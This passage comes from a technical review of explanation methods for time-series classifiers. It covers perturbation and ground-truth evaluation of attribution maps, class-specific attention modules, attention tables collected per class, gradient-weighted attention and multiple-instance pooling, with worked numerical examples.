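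The February study proposes that a classifier may have learned to associate a replacement value with one of the classes, as in the normal recording above. Replacing "important" points with that value then leaves a prediction of that class unchanged, or even strengthens it, however good the map is. The UCR series have a mean of zero, so a stretch of zeros is a flat line at the average level, which may well resemble one class more than another.

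The experiment with constants fits this account. On FordB, the adjusted score for InceptionTime's occlusion maps was −0.08 when the replacement was −1, 0.02 when it was 0 and 0.04 when it was 0.5. On Wafer, it ranged from −0.42 at −1.5 to 0.06 at 1. The best constant also varied with the dataset and the network. The study cites an older experiment with 16 replacement strategies, in which no more than about 60% of the recordings in most datasets ever changed their predicted class. The account may help explain that result too.

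This evidence is indirect. A more direct check would be to give the classifier a series in which every point is set to the replacement value. If the classifier assigns that series to class 0 with near certainty, replacing points can hardly lower the probability of class 0.

Šimić and colleagues independently found a class difference on FordA, using ResNet, but explain it differently. Their network needed fewer time points to recognise a faulty engine than a healthy one. For a faulty engine, the probability therefore fell soon after the test began, while much of the evidence for a healthy one remained after the same number of steps. The best replacements also differed between the two classes, which they attribute to the kind of pattern the network relied on in each. The two explanations are compatible, because if the network recognises a class by the absence of a fault, the evidence for that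 class is spread over the whole recording and the class also resembles a flat line.

### Checking against known locations

In June 2025, Baer and colleagues followed up the February study with eight synthetic datasets, each with two classes and 150 time points per series. Every series consists of random noise plus a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a gradual rise at a random position. In four datasets, this pattern is twice as high in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it is twice as long (60 points against 30). They again trained ResNet and InceptionTime, and made maps with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

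They scored the maps by precision and recall. For a given threshold, precision is the share of highlighted points that lie inside the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern that the map highlights. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve, and the area under it is the AUC-PR. A random map scores about as much as the share of the series that the pattern covers, so a longer pattern gives a higher score for free. The normalised version corrects for this:

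$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - \text{share}}{1 - \text{share}} .$$

An AUC-PR of 0.7 normalises to 0.5 when the pattern covers 40% of the series and to 0.63 when it covers 20%. The next table shows the normalised scores, averaged over the two networks and three methods.

| Pattern | Difference between classes | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | height | 0.19 | 0.24 |
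| Pulse | height | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Sine wave | height | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Gradual rise | height | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Level shift | length | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pulse | length | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Sine wave | length | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gradual rise | length | 0.11 | 0.16 |

By this measure, the maps were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets. By the degradation score, they were better for class 0 in all but the two level-shift datasets, where both tests gave low scores and the classes differed less. The two scores were also at most weakly correlated across individual series, with rank correlations from −0.18 to 0.29 when calculated separately for each class and dataset. For sine waves that differed in height, the correlation was −0.18 in class 0 and 0.11 in class 1.

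Erasing part of a high or long pattern makes a class 1 series look more like class 0, so one would expect the perturbation test to react more strongly to class 1. The opposite happened, and the idea that replacement values resemble a class cannot explain why, at least in this simple form. Baer and colleagues conclude that the two tests measure different things. They also caution that they studied only simple univariate series, two networks and three general-purpose methods.

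### Models that use part of a pattern, or something else

One test checks what the model relies on and the other checks where the pattern lies, so they can disagree even about a perfect map if the model does not need the whole pattern. Baer and colleagues suggest this happened with the level shifts, where the maps tended to mark the points of change rather than the plateau between them.

Suppose a network recognises a level shift by its edges alone, using ten points just inside the pattern. A perfectly faithful map ranks those ten points first and the other 140 in random order. If the pattern is 60 points long, this map has an AUC-PR of 0.57 and a normalised score of only 0.28. If it is 30 points long, the normalised score is 0.42. The ground-truth test thus gives the class with the shorter pattern a higher score, as it did for the level shifts that differed in length, even though the map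 is equally faithful for both classes. The perturbation test may also underrate the map, because erasing the edge of a plateau leaves a new edge a few points further in.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, had already objected that ground-truth tests assume the model uses all of the planted pattern and nothing else. Their own synthetic task shows why a model might not use all of it. The class depends on the frequencies of two short waves, as in drXAI's test. The fastest wave completes ten cycles, but a network may need only a few to recognise the frequency. Šimić and colleagues make the same point and say that precision and recall may be misleading measures of faithfulness.

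Points outside the pattern can still carry information about the class. Baer and colleagues standardised each series, so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A level shift raises the mean of the whole series, so standardising lowers the background. With a 60-point shift, the background ends up at about −0.36 if the shift has a height of 1 and at about −0.57 if it has a height of 2. A network could therefore tell the two classes apart from the 90 background points, and a faithful map of that network would score lower for highlighting them. The other patterns also affect the background, because a higher or longer pattern increases the standard deviation, and standardising then shrinks the background noise more.

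*AnchorMoE* (2026), which introduces an interpretable classifier, deliberately includes a second clue to the class in one of its four synthetic datasets. A short pattern defines the class, but a weak offset along the whole of the last channel also varies with the class. The answer key marks only the pattern. This is a sensible test of whether a map concentrates on the strongest evidence, but if a network used the offset, a map that faithfully showed this would look wrong.

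### Several replacements instead of one

The usual advice is to repeat a perturbation test with several replacements. In the largest comparison, Šimić and colleagues tested 23 replacements with 12 attribution methods and five kinds of network on five UCR datasets. No replacement was best in every case. On a dataset of fetal heartbeats, copying the neighbouring stretch worked best with ResNet, while zeros or the series' own mean worked best with InceptionTime, although both are convolutional networks. The right replacement therefore depends on both the data and what the network has learned. They recommend three defaults: zeros, the mean, and a filter that keeps only abrupt changes between neighbouring points.

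They combine the results, weighting each replacement by how well it separates important from unimportant points. Their index of this separation is the harmonic mean of two numbers. The first is a degradation score that gives most weight to the first few steps. The second is the share of recordings with a positive score minus the share with a negative one. Each replacement produces a ranking of the attribution methods, weighted by the square of that replacement's best index value. In their example, the best value is 0.049 with uniform noise and 0.451 with the mean, which gives weights of 0.002 and 0.203, so the ranking based on noise hardly counts.

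This is a reasonable protection against useless replacements, and an untrained network correctly got index values close to zero, but it does not protect against gaps between classes. Suppose half the recordings score 0.40 and the other half 0.01. All the scores are positive, so the second number is a perfect 1 and the index is 0.34, the same as if every recording scored 0.205. Since the February study found that the replacements with the best averages often had the largest gaps, the weighting may even favour replacements with large gaps.

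Recent papers increasingly test explanations with more than one kind of replacement value. *GRAIL* (2026) scores every explanation twice, once with neutral values that fall outside the range of realistic data and once with generated values that are realistic. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) tests a classifier that first describes each stretch of a series by a set of proportions that sum to one. Replacing these with zeros produces an input that could never occur, so the paper also tries equal proportions and the average proportions from the training data.

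*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* uses four replacements and measures how much they lower the accuracy of a committee of independent "referee" classifiers. Using a committee makes the result less dependent on one network's quirks. It also changes what the test measures, as in the comparison of dCAM with SHAP, because the referees may rely on stretches that the explained classifier did not use.

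### Training on damaged recordings

During training, Turbé and colleagues replaced a random share of each series, up to 80%, with Gaussian noise in blocks of up to seven points. They then used the same noise in the perturbation test. They argued that because the network had been trained on such noise, any drop in probability must come from lost information rather than unfamiliar input. An older approach removes the top-ranked points from the training data and trains a new network, but the new network may rely on different points than the one under study.

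They compared six attribution methods on a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a transformer, using their synthetic data, FordA and heart recordings. Sampled Shapley values came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On the synthetic data with the transformer, for example, they scored 0.94, compared with 0.41 for a random map. KernelSHAP did about as well as random maps in every combination. All six methods were better at ranking points than at measuring their effect, so a point with 10% of the total importance did not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction. Papadeas and colleagues later used this test, under the name InterpretTime, in their study of segments.

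Šimić and colleagues object that the remedy requires control over training, so it cannot help someone who has to explain a finished model. It also leaves the class problem largely unsolved. The heart dataset has 5,020 recordings without a certain conduction fault and 1,857 with it. A network trained on damaged recordings learns to predict "no fault" when noise covers the evidence, because that guess is correct at least 73% of the time. In the test, noise would therefore lower the probability of "fault" much more than that of "no fault". The main results of Turbé and colleagues would not show this gap, because they give one figure per dataset and network.

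### Synthetic benchmarks and results by class

Researchers who want data with patterns at known locations have mostly written their own generators, which makes results hard to compare. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a shared Python package for generating such data. The user chooses a background for each class, such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal wave, and adds a pattern with a given height and length. The package places the pattern, records its position in every series and channel, and scores maps against that position. In the package's example, class 0 has a pulse and class 1 has a burst of waves, each covering 30 of 100 points.

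Like all synthetic tests, the package relies on the assumption that only the planted pattern distinguishes the classes, so an accurate model must be using it. But Baer warns that the generator may accidentally introduce other differences, such as a different average level, and that the model may learn those instead. The shift in the background after standardisation is one such difference. Training a second classifier on data with the pattern cut out would help to detect these differences, provided that the cut itself does not reveal the class. If that classifier's accuracy stays above chance, the answer key is missing at least one difference between the classes.

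Using more than one of the package's measures also helps when a map covers only part of the pattern. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of total importance that falls inside the pattern, and the pointing game checks only whether the single highest point does. In the example with the ten edge points, a map with all its importance on those points gets the maximum score on both, although its normalised AUC-PR is 0.28. High scores on these two measures with a low AUC-PR suggest that the map has found part of the pattern. Low scores on all three suggest that the map highlights points outside the pattern, or that the model relies on them.

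Reporting every score by class takes almost no extra work, because the tests already record the class of each series. The February study recommends doing this alongside its penalty, and the separate figures are more informative than the penalty alone, which cannot distinguish poor maps from an insensitive test. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) took a similar approach, extending the work of Turbé and colleagues by examining the whole distribution of score drops instead of only the average. A cluster of recordings with drops near zero is a warning sign, and splitting the distribution by class shows whether they all belong to the same class.

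For a class that does not react, the study suggests replacements that push the prediction towards a different class. In the earlier example, inserting pattern P into a normal recording would lower the probability of "normal", while inserting zeros could not. The class averages that Papadeas and colleagues used in their version of AUC Difference are replacements of this kind. But another class's pattern can change the prediction wherever it is inserted, so the test still has to compare inserting it at the highest-ranked points with inserting it at the lowest-ranked ones.

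## How can attention be made specific to a class?

The methods tested so far compute importance for whichever class the user names. A transformer produces attention weights every time it classifies a recording, without extra computation, but these weights are not specific to any class.

*Mantis* (2025) describes a typical design. This pretrained time-series classifier turns a recording into 32 vectors, called tokens, each representing one stretch of the series. It adds a class token, an extra vector that collects information from the others, and passes all 33 through six layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, so the network produces 48 matrices of attention weights. The final part of the network computes the class scores after that, so the weights are the same whichever class the user asks about. Other transformers have no class token. According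 to *QUEST* (2026), the default transformer in the Time Series Library, a code repository, joins the outputs of all the tokens and feeds them to one linear layer. The number of classes affects only that layer.

The simplest case is a single attention layer in which the class token gathers information from the time points, followed by a linear output. Leaving out the constant, the score of class $c$ is

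$$s_c = w_c \cdot \sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j a_j\,(w_c \cdot v_j),$$

and the class appears only in the output weights $w_c$. Take the recording with patterns P and Q at four time points, with P at points 2 and 3 and Q at point 4. Suppose the attention weights are 0.1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.4. They rank Q first for class 1, but they also rank it first for class 2, although Q adds nothing to the score of class 2.

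Combining attention across the layers of a deeper network still leaves it class-agnostic. A common method, called rollout, averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix because each token also keeps its own content, and multiplies the results for all the layers. This calculation does not use the class either, so *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) calls both raw attention and rollout class-agnostic by definition.

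The labels influence attention indirectly, through training, which is how LAXCAT's weights could differ between left-hand and right-hand movements. But within one recording, the weights mix whatever is useful for any class. A review of image methods, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), adds that a token can receive high attention without being important for the final class. Attention pooling usually has the same limitation, although Rehman and Mondal (2026) also try a version with separate weights for each class in *SEA-Net*.

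Researchers have made attention specific to a class while the network computes the weights, when they collect weights from many recordings, or after the prediction, using a gradient.

### Class-Specific Attention

*Class-Specific Attention (CSA) for Time-Series Classification* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes the attention weights depend on the class. In its opening example, a company's share price stays flat, rises or falls over ten time steps. One set of weights cannot suit all three classes, because steps 1 to 5 are enough to identify the falling price, steps 6 to 10 are more useful for the rising one, and the flat one may need all ten.

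Their module, CSA, sits after the last hidden layer of an existing network, which provides a feature vector for every training recording and time point. Learned matrices turn each feature vector into a key and a query, as in a transformer. Ordinary attention would then compare keys and queries within one recording. CSA first averages them over all the training recordings of a class, which gives a mean key $\bar k^{\,c}_t$ and a mean query $\bar q^{\,c}_t$ for each time point $t$ of class $c$. It then compares these averages:

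$$S_c[t,u] = \bar k^{\,c}_t \cdot \bar q^{\,c}_u .$$

If we multiply out the averages, each cell is the mean similarity between time $t$ in one member of the class and time $u$ in another, over all pairs of members. A cell's value is high if something recurs at the same times throughout the class.

A high cell does not help to identify the class if it is just as high in the others. Hao and colleagues therefore calculate $S_{\text{other}}$, the average of the other classes' matrices, and replace $S_c$ with

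$$S_c + |S_c - S_{\text{other}}| .$$

A softmax then turns each row of the result into attention weights, giving a matrix $A^c$ for the class.

As a side effect of the absolute value, $S_c$ cancels out when it is smaller than $S_{\text{other}}$, and the sum is just $S_{\text{other}}$. When $S_c$ is larger, the sum is $2S_c - S_{\text{other}}$. The sum is therefore always the larger of these two expressions. The table shows three cells, with the attention weights they would get if they made up a whole row. The last column omits the absolute value and uses $2S_c - S_{\text{other}}$ throughout.

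| Cell: $S_c$, $S_{\text{other}}$ | Sum | Weight from $S_c$ alone | Weight from the sum | Weight from $2S_c - S_{\text{other}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular to the class: 3, 1 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Shared: 3, 3 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Particular to the others: 1, 3 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

The step works for the first two cells, raising the one particular to the class well above the shared one. But it also raises the third cell, where the class itself scores low, to the level of the shared one. A value of 0 instead of 1 would make no difference, since the pair (0, 3) also gives 3. The absence of a pattern can identify a class, like the missing dip in the "gun draw" recording, and this could justify paying attention to such cells. But they should then rank above shared cells, which identify nothing, and they do not. Leaving out the absolute value would be more sensible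 for anyone who reads $A^c$ as a picture of class $c$.

Averaging the other classes causes a second problem, which also affects mean contrast. If a cell has similarities of 3, 3 and 0 in three classes, $S_{\text{other}}$ for class 1 is 1.5 and the sum is 4.5. CSA thus promotes the cell for class 1 even though it doesn't help distinguish class 1 from class 2, which may be the only other likely class.

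The module next uses the weights to change the features. From each feature vector $\ell_t$ of a recording it computes a value vector $v_t$, and it then produces a separate version of the features for each class:

$$o^c_t = \ell_t + \sigma \sum_u A^c_{t,u}\, v_u ,$$

where $\sigma$ is a learned number. An ordinary output layer would mix all these versions together. CSA gives each class its own output weights $\omega_c$ and constant $\beta_c$, and applies them only to that class's version, averaged over time. In an FCN with four classes, the score of class 1 therefore depends only on the first of four versions.

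Because the averaging over time is linear, the score of an FCN with CSA takes a simpler form:

$$s_c = \omega_c \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ell_t + \sigma \sum_u \alpha^c_u\, v_u\Big) + \beta_c, \qquad \alpha^c_u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t A^c_{t,u} .$$

The matrix reduces to one weight $\alpha^c_u$ for each time point and class. The network can classify a new recording without a label because it keeps the matrices from training and applies all of them, so every test series gets the same matrices. For the rising share price, the weights might be higher at steps 6 to 10 whatever the new series does at those steps. $A^c$ is therefore closer to a global explanation of a class than to an explanation of one decision.

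Fixed weights also require patterns that occur at the same time in every recording. If a burst can occur anywhere, averaging spreads it over the whole series, and the mean keys and queries are nearly the same at every time point. The softmax then gives each point a weight of about $1/T$, so the score depends only on the plain average of the features, and an ordinary FCN could compute the same score with different output weights. Many UCR series are already aligned, so the problem may not show up on them, but it would matter for recordings cut at arbitrary moments from a continuous stream.

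The formula can be used to map a single recording. Time point $u$ contributes $\omega_c \cdot (\ell_u/T + \sigma\alpha^c_u v_u)$ to the score of class $c$, and these contributions add up to the score minus the constant. This map is a class activation map for the modified network, so it is class-conditional and changes with the recording. Hao and colleagues report no such maps.

### What Class-Specific Attention adds to accuracy

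Hao and colleagues tested how CSA affects accuracy. They added it to five networks and ran each with and without it on 28 multivariate and 12 univariate datasets, averaging five runs. The networks were FCN, an LSTM, a combination of the two (LSTM-FCN), and two that already used attention, TapNet and CNN-ATN. TapNet also builds a prototype of each class from the training labels, and CNN-ATN is a convolutional network with attention over channels and time. Some runs of TapNet and CNN-ATN exceeded the available memory, which left 131 multivariate comparisons and 60 univariate ones. The mean changes are relative to the accuracy without CSA.

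| Base network | Multivariate: better (significantly) | Mean change | Univariate: better (significantly) | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 21 of 28 (3) | 2.5% | 9 of 12 (0) | 0.6% |
| LSTM | 22 of 28 (2) | 3.6% | 9 of 12 (7) | 11.3% |
| LSTM-FCN | 21 of 28 (4) | 2.8% | 11 of 12 (0) | 1.2% |
| TapNet | 13 of 27 (5) | 5.4% | 9 of 12 (1) | 0.8% |
| CNN-ATN | 11 of 20 (1) | 1.0% | 10 of 12 (0) | 0.6% |
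| All | 67% (11%) | | 80% (13%) | |

CSA improved accuracy in most comparisons, but rarely by a statistically significant amount. Seven of the eight significant gains on univariate data came from the LSTM, the weakest of the five networks there. On one dataset of bone outlines, CSA raised the LSTM's accuracy from 0.428 to 0.580, but an FCN without CSA reached 0.604. On multivariate data, CSA helped the three networks without attention in 76% of cases and the two with attention in 51%. TapNet did worse with CSA on nine of 27 datasets, and on one of them its accuracy fell from 0.736 to 0.636.

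Relative changes can also make small gains look large. FCN's biggest gain, 28%, came from a ten-class dataset of insect wingbeats, where accuracy rose from 0.108 to 0.138, barely above guessing. Without that dataset, FCN's mean gain on multivariate data drops from 2.5% to 1.6%.

One experiment removed the comparison with the other classes and applied the softmax directly to $S_c$. With FCN on the multivariate data, the full module did better than this reduced version on 19 of 28 datasets and worse on five, with a mean advantage of 0.7%. Most of the gain must therefore come from the rest of the module, such as the averages by class, the separate output weights or the extra parameters. A comparison with an ordinary self-attention module in the same place would have shown how much the class labels contribute.

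The paper does not test whether the weights explain the network's decisions. Its one illustration plots a few features of randomly chosen recordings before and after CSA. The plots show that CSA strengthens some features and weakens others, but they average over time, so they cannot show which part of the series was responsible. Higher accuracy is not evidence that the weights explain the decisions, because a module can improve predictions by using weights that no one could interpret as importance.

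### Attention collected over a class

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, train a standard transformer and use class information after training to make its attention class-specific. They suspect that attention highlights anything important, whichever class it supports. If so, adding up the attention from many recordings of one class should make evidence for other classes less prominent.

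Schwenke and Atzmueller first simplify the data with a method called SAX, which replaces each measurement with one of a few symbols, such as low, middle and high. Their experiments used three or five symbols. They then train a transformer to classify these symbol series. For each recording, they merge the attention matrices of all heads and layers into one by taking the maximum or the sum at each position.

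Their first method, Local Attention-based Symbolic Abstraction (LASA), uses the merged matrix to shorten a single recording. It reduces the matrix to one attention value per time point and applies two thresholds. LASA keeps points above the upper threshold, replaces each run of points between the thresholds with a single point that has the run's median value, and removes points below the lower threshold. For example, suppose six points have attention values of 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.9 and 1.1, which average 1. With thresholds of 1 and 0.83, LASA removes point 1, replaces points 2 to 4 with one point at position 3, and keeps points 5 and 6. Half of the points remain, and straight lines fill the gaps between them.

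To test whether the shortened series still contain the necessary information, Schwenke and Atzmueller trained new transformers on them. On average, one setting removed 46% of the data points and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, while another removed 97% and lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points. These averages include many networks that had learned little to begin with. Among runs in which the transformer's accuracy was above 75%, the first setting removed 48% of the data points and lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, and the second removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 26.6 percentage points.

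LASA is not class-specific, because the shortened series is the same whichever class the user asks about. Schwenke and Atzmueller also found that the best thresholds differed between classes of the same dataset, which they take as a further sign that attention is not class-specific. As in other tests that train a new network, the new network may use the remaining points differently from the original.

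The Global Coherence Representation (GCR) makes attention class-specific by collecting it in a separate set of tables for each class, with a cell for every pair of symbols at every pair of time points. If a training recording has "high" at time 2 and "low" at time 7, its attention from time 2 to time 7 goes into the "high at 2, low at 7" cell for the recording's class. With five symbols and 100 time points, each class has 250,000 cells. A condensed version, the Global Trend Matrix, merges the cells until one value remains for each symbol at each time point, or 500 per class. It shows which symbols typically receive attention at each stage of the series.

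The program can also use the tables to classify a new recording. For each class, it adds the values of the cells that match the recording and divides the sum by the highest possible total for that class. Suppose there are two symbols and three time points, and the condensed table of class 1 gives "high" the values (4, 1, 0) and "low" the values (0, 1, 2). The highest possible total is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. The series high, low, low reaches this total, so its score for class 1 is 1. If class 2 has (3, 3, 1) for "high" and (1, 0, 1) for "low", the same series gets 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 out of a possible 7, or 0.57, so the program chooses class 1.

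When the tables add up attention, a symbol can score highly because it is common in the class, even if it receives little attention in each recording. Dividing each cell by the number of recordings that contributed to it removes this effect, but a single unusual recording can then dominate a cell with few contributions. Neither version was better on every dataset.

### Thresholds and penalties

A table for one class takes no account of the others, so a pattern that two classes share appears in both. The penalty variant addresses this. Whenever a recording adds attention to a cell of its own class, the program subtracts some from the same cell of every other class. In one of two versions, it first divides each recording's attention by the number of recordings in the class. Let $m_c$ be the sum of these values for class $c$ in a given cell. If an undefined variable in the published pseudocode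 stands for the value just calculated, which seems to be the intention, then with $C$ classes the cell ends up as

$$C\,m_c - \sum_{d \neq c} m_d .$$

With two classes this is $2m_c - m_{\text{other}}$, the same expression as in Class-Specific Attention but without the absolute value. The pairs (3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 3) give 5, 3 and −1, so a cell specific to the other class now correctly ranks last. But with more classes, the penalty still does not distinguish between close and remote classes. The second version weights additions and penalties by class frequency, with an entropy-based formula, and its penalties are smaller.

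The threshold variant ignores attention below a limit based on the average, which shows how much of the useful information lies in the high values. Schwenke and Atzmueller used the tables as classifiers on the well-trained runs. Without a threshold, the tables' accuracy was 2.6 points below the transformer's. With three different thresholds, it was 2.5 to 5.1 points below, so a suitable threshold loses almost no accuracy. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best-performing kind of table in each case. No single kind came closer than 4.3 points to the transformer on average.

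### How well the class tables reproduce a model's decisions

A class table is useful as an explanation only if it reflects the transformer. Schwenke and Atzmueller measured how often the tables and the transformer chose the same class for test recordings. They used 37 univariate datasets with up to 500 time points and several network sizes. Only 38 of the 170 runs counted as well trained. For comparison, they also trained a shapelet classifier, which uses no attention. The table below gives the agreement in the well-trained runs.

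| Summary | Built from the true labels | Built from the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Class tables | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Class tables with penalty | 0.82 | |
| Best of all table variants | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Shapelets, best version | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The penalty improved agreement, which suggests that removing shared attention brings the tables closer to what separates the classes for the network. However, two reasonably accurate classifiers agree most of the time even if they work in completely different ways. Shapelets reach an agreement of 0.85 without access to the transformer's attention, which makes the tables' 0.86 less impressive. Over all 170 runs, including the poorly trained ones, the gap was wider, at 0.86 against 0.80.

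It would also be useful to compare the attention-based tables with tables built from equal attention weights. Those would count how often each symbol occurs at each time in a class, and could still classify many recordings correctly. If they agreed with the transformer nearly as often as the attention-based tables do, attention would be adding very little.

The tables' certainty gives some indication of when they are unreliable. When the tables are built from the transformer's predictions, agreement over all runs was about 0.88 for the best variants. It rose to 0.98 among the tenth of recordings with the highest certainty.

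Even perfect agreement would apply only to the transformer trained on symbols. That network and one trained on the original measurements chose the same class in only 66% of test cases, so a user who wants to explain the second network would have a summary of a rather different one. Attention also varies between networks trained for the same task. With one way of merging the attention matrices, two networks' matrices for the same recording were 0.72 apart on average, nearly as far as one network's matrices for different recordings of the same class (0.78).

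Like Class-Specific Attention, the tables depend on patterns having a fixed position. In a small experiment, Schwenke and Atzmueller created sequences of ten zeros and ones in which the class is the number of ones, wherever they occur. A transformer classified more than 98% of them correctly, compared with 31% for the tables. Using every possible sequence as training data lowered the tables' accuracy to 25%.

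A plausible explanation for that figure is that the tables assign almost every sequence to class 5. If all attention weights are equal, a one in the condensed table of class $k$ has the value $k/10$ at every position and a zero has the value $1-k/10$. For class 5, both values are 0.5, so every sequence reaches the highest possible total and scores 1. For other classes, only a sequence of all ones or all zeros can score 1. Class 5 is the correct answer for 252 of the 1,024 sequences, or 25%. The transformer solves the task by combining information across positions, which a table of typical values at each position cannot show.

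### Gradient-weighted attention

Instead of summarising a class, the third approach explains a single decision of an unmodified transformer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by a gradient that measures how strongly the class score depends on it. If $A_h$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in some layer, the weighted matrix for that layer is

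$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A_h \odot A_h)^+\big], \qquad \nabla A_h = \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_h} .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell, the plus sign replaces negative values with zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. The class enters only through $s_c$ in the gradient. The attention weights are the same for every class, so making a map for each class requires repeating only the backward pass.

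In the one-layer example, the derivative of $s_c$ with respect to the attention weight $a_j$ is $w_c \cdot v_j$. Suppose its values are (0, 6, 6, 2.5) for class 1 and (0, 6, 6, 0) for class 2. Multiplying each value by its attention weight gives the following map for each class.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 (P) | Point 3 (P) | Point 4 (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, any class | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
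| Weighted attention, class 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Weighted attention, class 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

These are the same shares as in the earlier network's class activation map, and they add up to the class scores of 4 and 3. Attention alone ranked Q first for both classes, but the weighted version correctly gives it no importance for class 2. The product also doesn't depend on the arbitrary way a network splits each point's contribution between its attention weight and its value vector. A network that gave every point a weight of 0.25 and compensated with larger or smaller value vectors would have a flat attention map but the same weighted map.

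With several layers, information can reach the class token indirectly, so the method keeps a running matrix $R$ of how much each token depends on each of the others. It starts as the identity matrix, and each layer in turn updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R .$$

Suppose the class token has a weighted attention of 0.5 to token 2 in the second of two layers, and token 2 has a weighted attention of 0.4 to token 3 in the first. Token 3 then gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through token 2, plus any contribution from the class token's direct attention to it. After the last layer, the class token's row of $R$ is the explanation. Rollout multiplies matrices in much the same way but without the gradient, so its result cannot depend on the class.

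The transformer's design limits what such a map can show for time series. In a network like the one in *Mantis*, the map would have 32 values, so each would cover about 16 points of a 512-point series. If the network joins all its outputs instead of using a class token, there is no single row to read, so the user has to decide how to combine the rows. *QUEST* reports that adding a class token consistently improved the standard transformer's results on UEA datasets, so the design that is easier to explain need not be less accurate.

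### Class-conditional, but not contrastive

Chefer and colleagues describe their maps as class-dependent, and each class does have its own map. But the maps are class-conditional, and pattern P still ranks first for class 1 in the example. Explaining $s_1 - s_2$ instead of $s_1$ leaves only Q, as it does with class activation maps.

Subtracting one class's map from another's generally does not give the map for the difference between their scores, because the method sets negative products to zero and multiplies matrices across layers. Integrated gradients does allow this subtraction. As with other gradient methods, using the probability instead of the score also changes the map.

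Setting negative values to zero also hides evidence against a class. If Q lowered the score of class 2, its importance for class 2 would still be zero, the same as for an irrelevant point. Because the method removes negative values before averaging over heads, it can also assign importance to a point that has no net effect on the score. If two heads contribute +1 and −1 at the same point, their effects cancel, but the method sets the −1 to zero and averages the result to 0.5. Keeping the signed products preserves evidence against a class, at least for a network with a single attention layer, where they still add up to the score.

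An earlier version, from 2020, is more elaborate. Chefer and colleagues replace the raw attention weights with relevance values, which they obtain by passing the output for the chosen class backwards through the network while keeping their total constant from layer to layer. On photographs, this version outperformed raw attention and rollout. The newer version is easier to program and also works for transformers that combine two kinds of input, such as text and images. In later research along these lines, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, propose a method for image transformers that guides the direction of the gradient to cover more of the relevant regions.

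Maps for different classes can look much alike even when the formula includes the class. Chefer and colleagues found that several older gradient and relevance methods produced almost the same map for every class, even for photographs of two different objects. For a time series, two nearly identical maps could mean that the method is insensitive to the class, or that the classes share their evidence, as with P. Replacing the highlighted stretch and recording each class score separately can help tell these cases apart. If both scores fall by about the same amount, the classes share the evidence, but if only one falls, the other class's map is wrong.

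## Can a model score every time point for every class?

Gradient-weighted attention gives each class its own map, but only after the network has made its prediction. A network can instead be built to score every time point for every class first and compute the class scores from those values. The map is then an intermediate step of the prediction and needs almost no extra computation.

It is hard to train a model to score every time point because the training data usually has labels only for whole series. An archive may record which patients had a heart attack, but hardly ever which part of each trace shows it. Multiple instance learning is a family of methods for learning from such labels.

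### A series as a bag of time points

In multiple instance learning, each label applies to a group, called a bag, and the members of the bag, called instances, are unlabelled. Researchers use it for microscope slides when a pathologist has labelled a whole slide as cancerous without marking which patches contain the tumour. In the classical version, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and the model has to identify the positive instances.

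Early and colleagues treat a time series as a bag and its time points as the instances. Their method, MILLET, drops the classical rule that one positive instance makes the bag positive, so a class score can combine any mix of evidence for and against the class. MILLET keeps an FCN, ResNet or InceptionTime network up to its last convolutional layer, which outputs a feature vector $z_t$ for each time point. It replaces only the global average pooling.

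They compare four replacements. Three use an attention weight $a_t$ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from $z_t$. Unlike a transformer's attention weights, these need not add up to one. Each class has the usual output weights $w_c$ and constant $b_c$.

| Pooling | Class score | Value in the map at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | $w_c \cdot \big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t z_t\big) + b_c$ | $a_t$ |
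| Instance | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (w_c \cdot z_t + b_c)$ | $w_c \cdot z_t + b_c$ |
| Additive | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (w_c \cdot a_t z_t + b_c)$ | $a_t\,(w_c \cdot a_t z_t + b_c)$ |
| Conjunctive | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t\,(w_c \cdot z_t + b_c)$ | $a_t\,(w_c \cdot z_t + b_c)$ |

Conjunctive pooling is their own proposal. It is named for the idea that a time point matters only if both its attention weight and the class's score for it are large.

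One of the UCR datasets contains the electricity use of washing machines, tumble dryers and dishwashers. MILLET's maps suggested that the network associated long periods of low use with washing machines and high spikes with tumble dryers. A two-class example could have four time points, with no use at point 1, low use at points 2 and 3, and a spike at point 4. In this example, the constants $b_c$ are zero.

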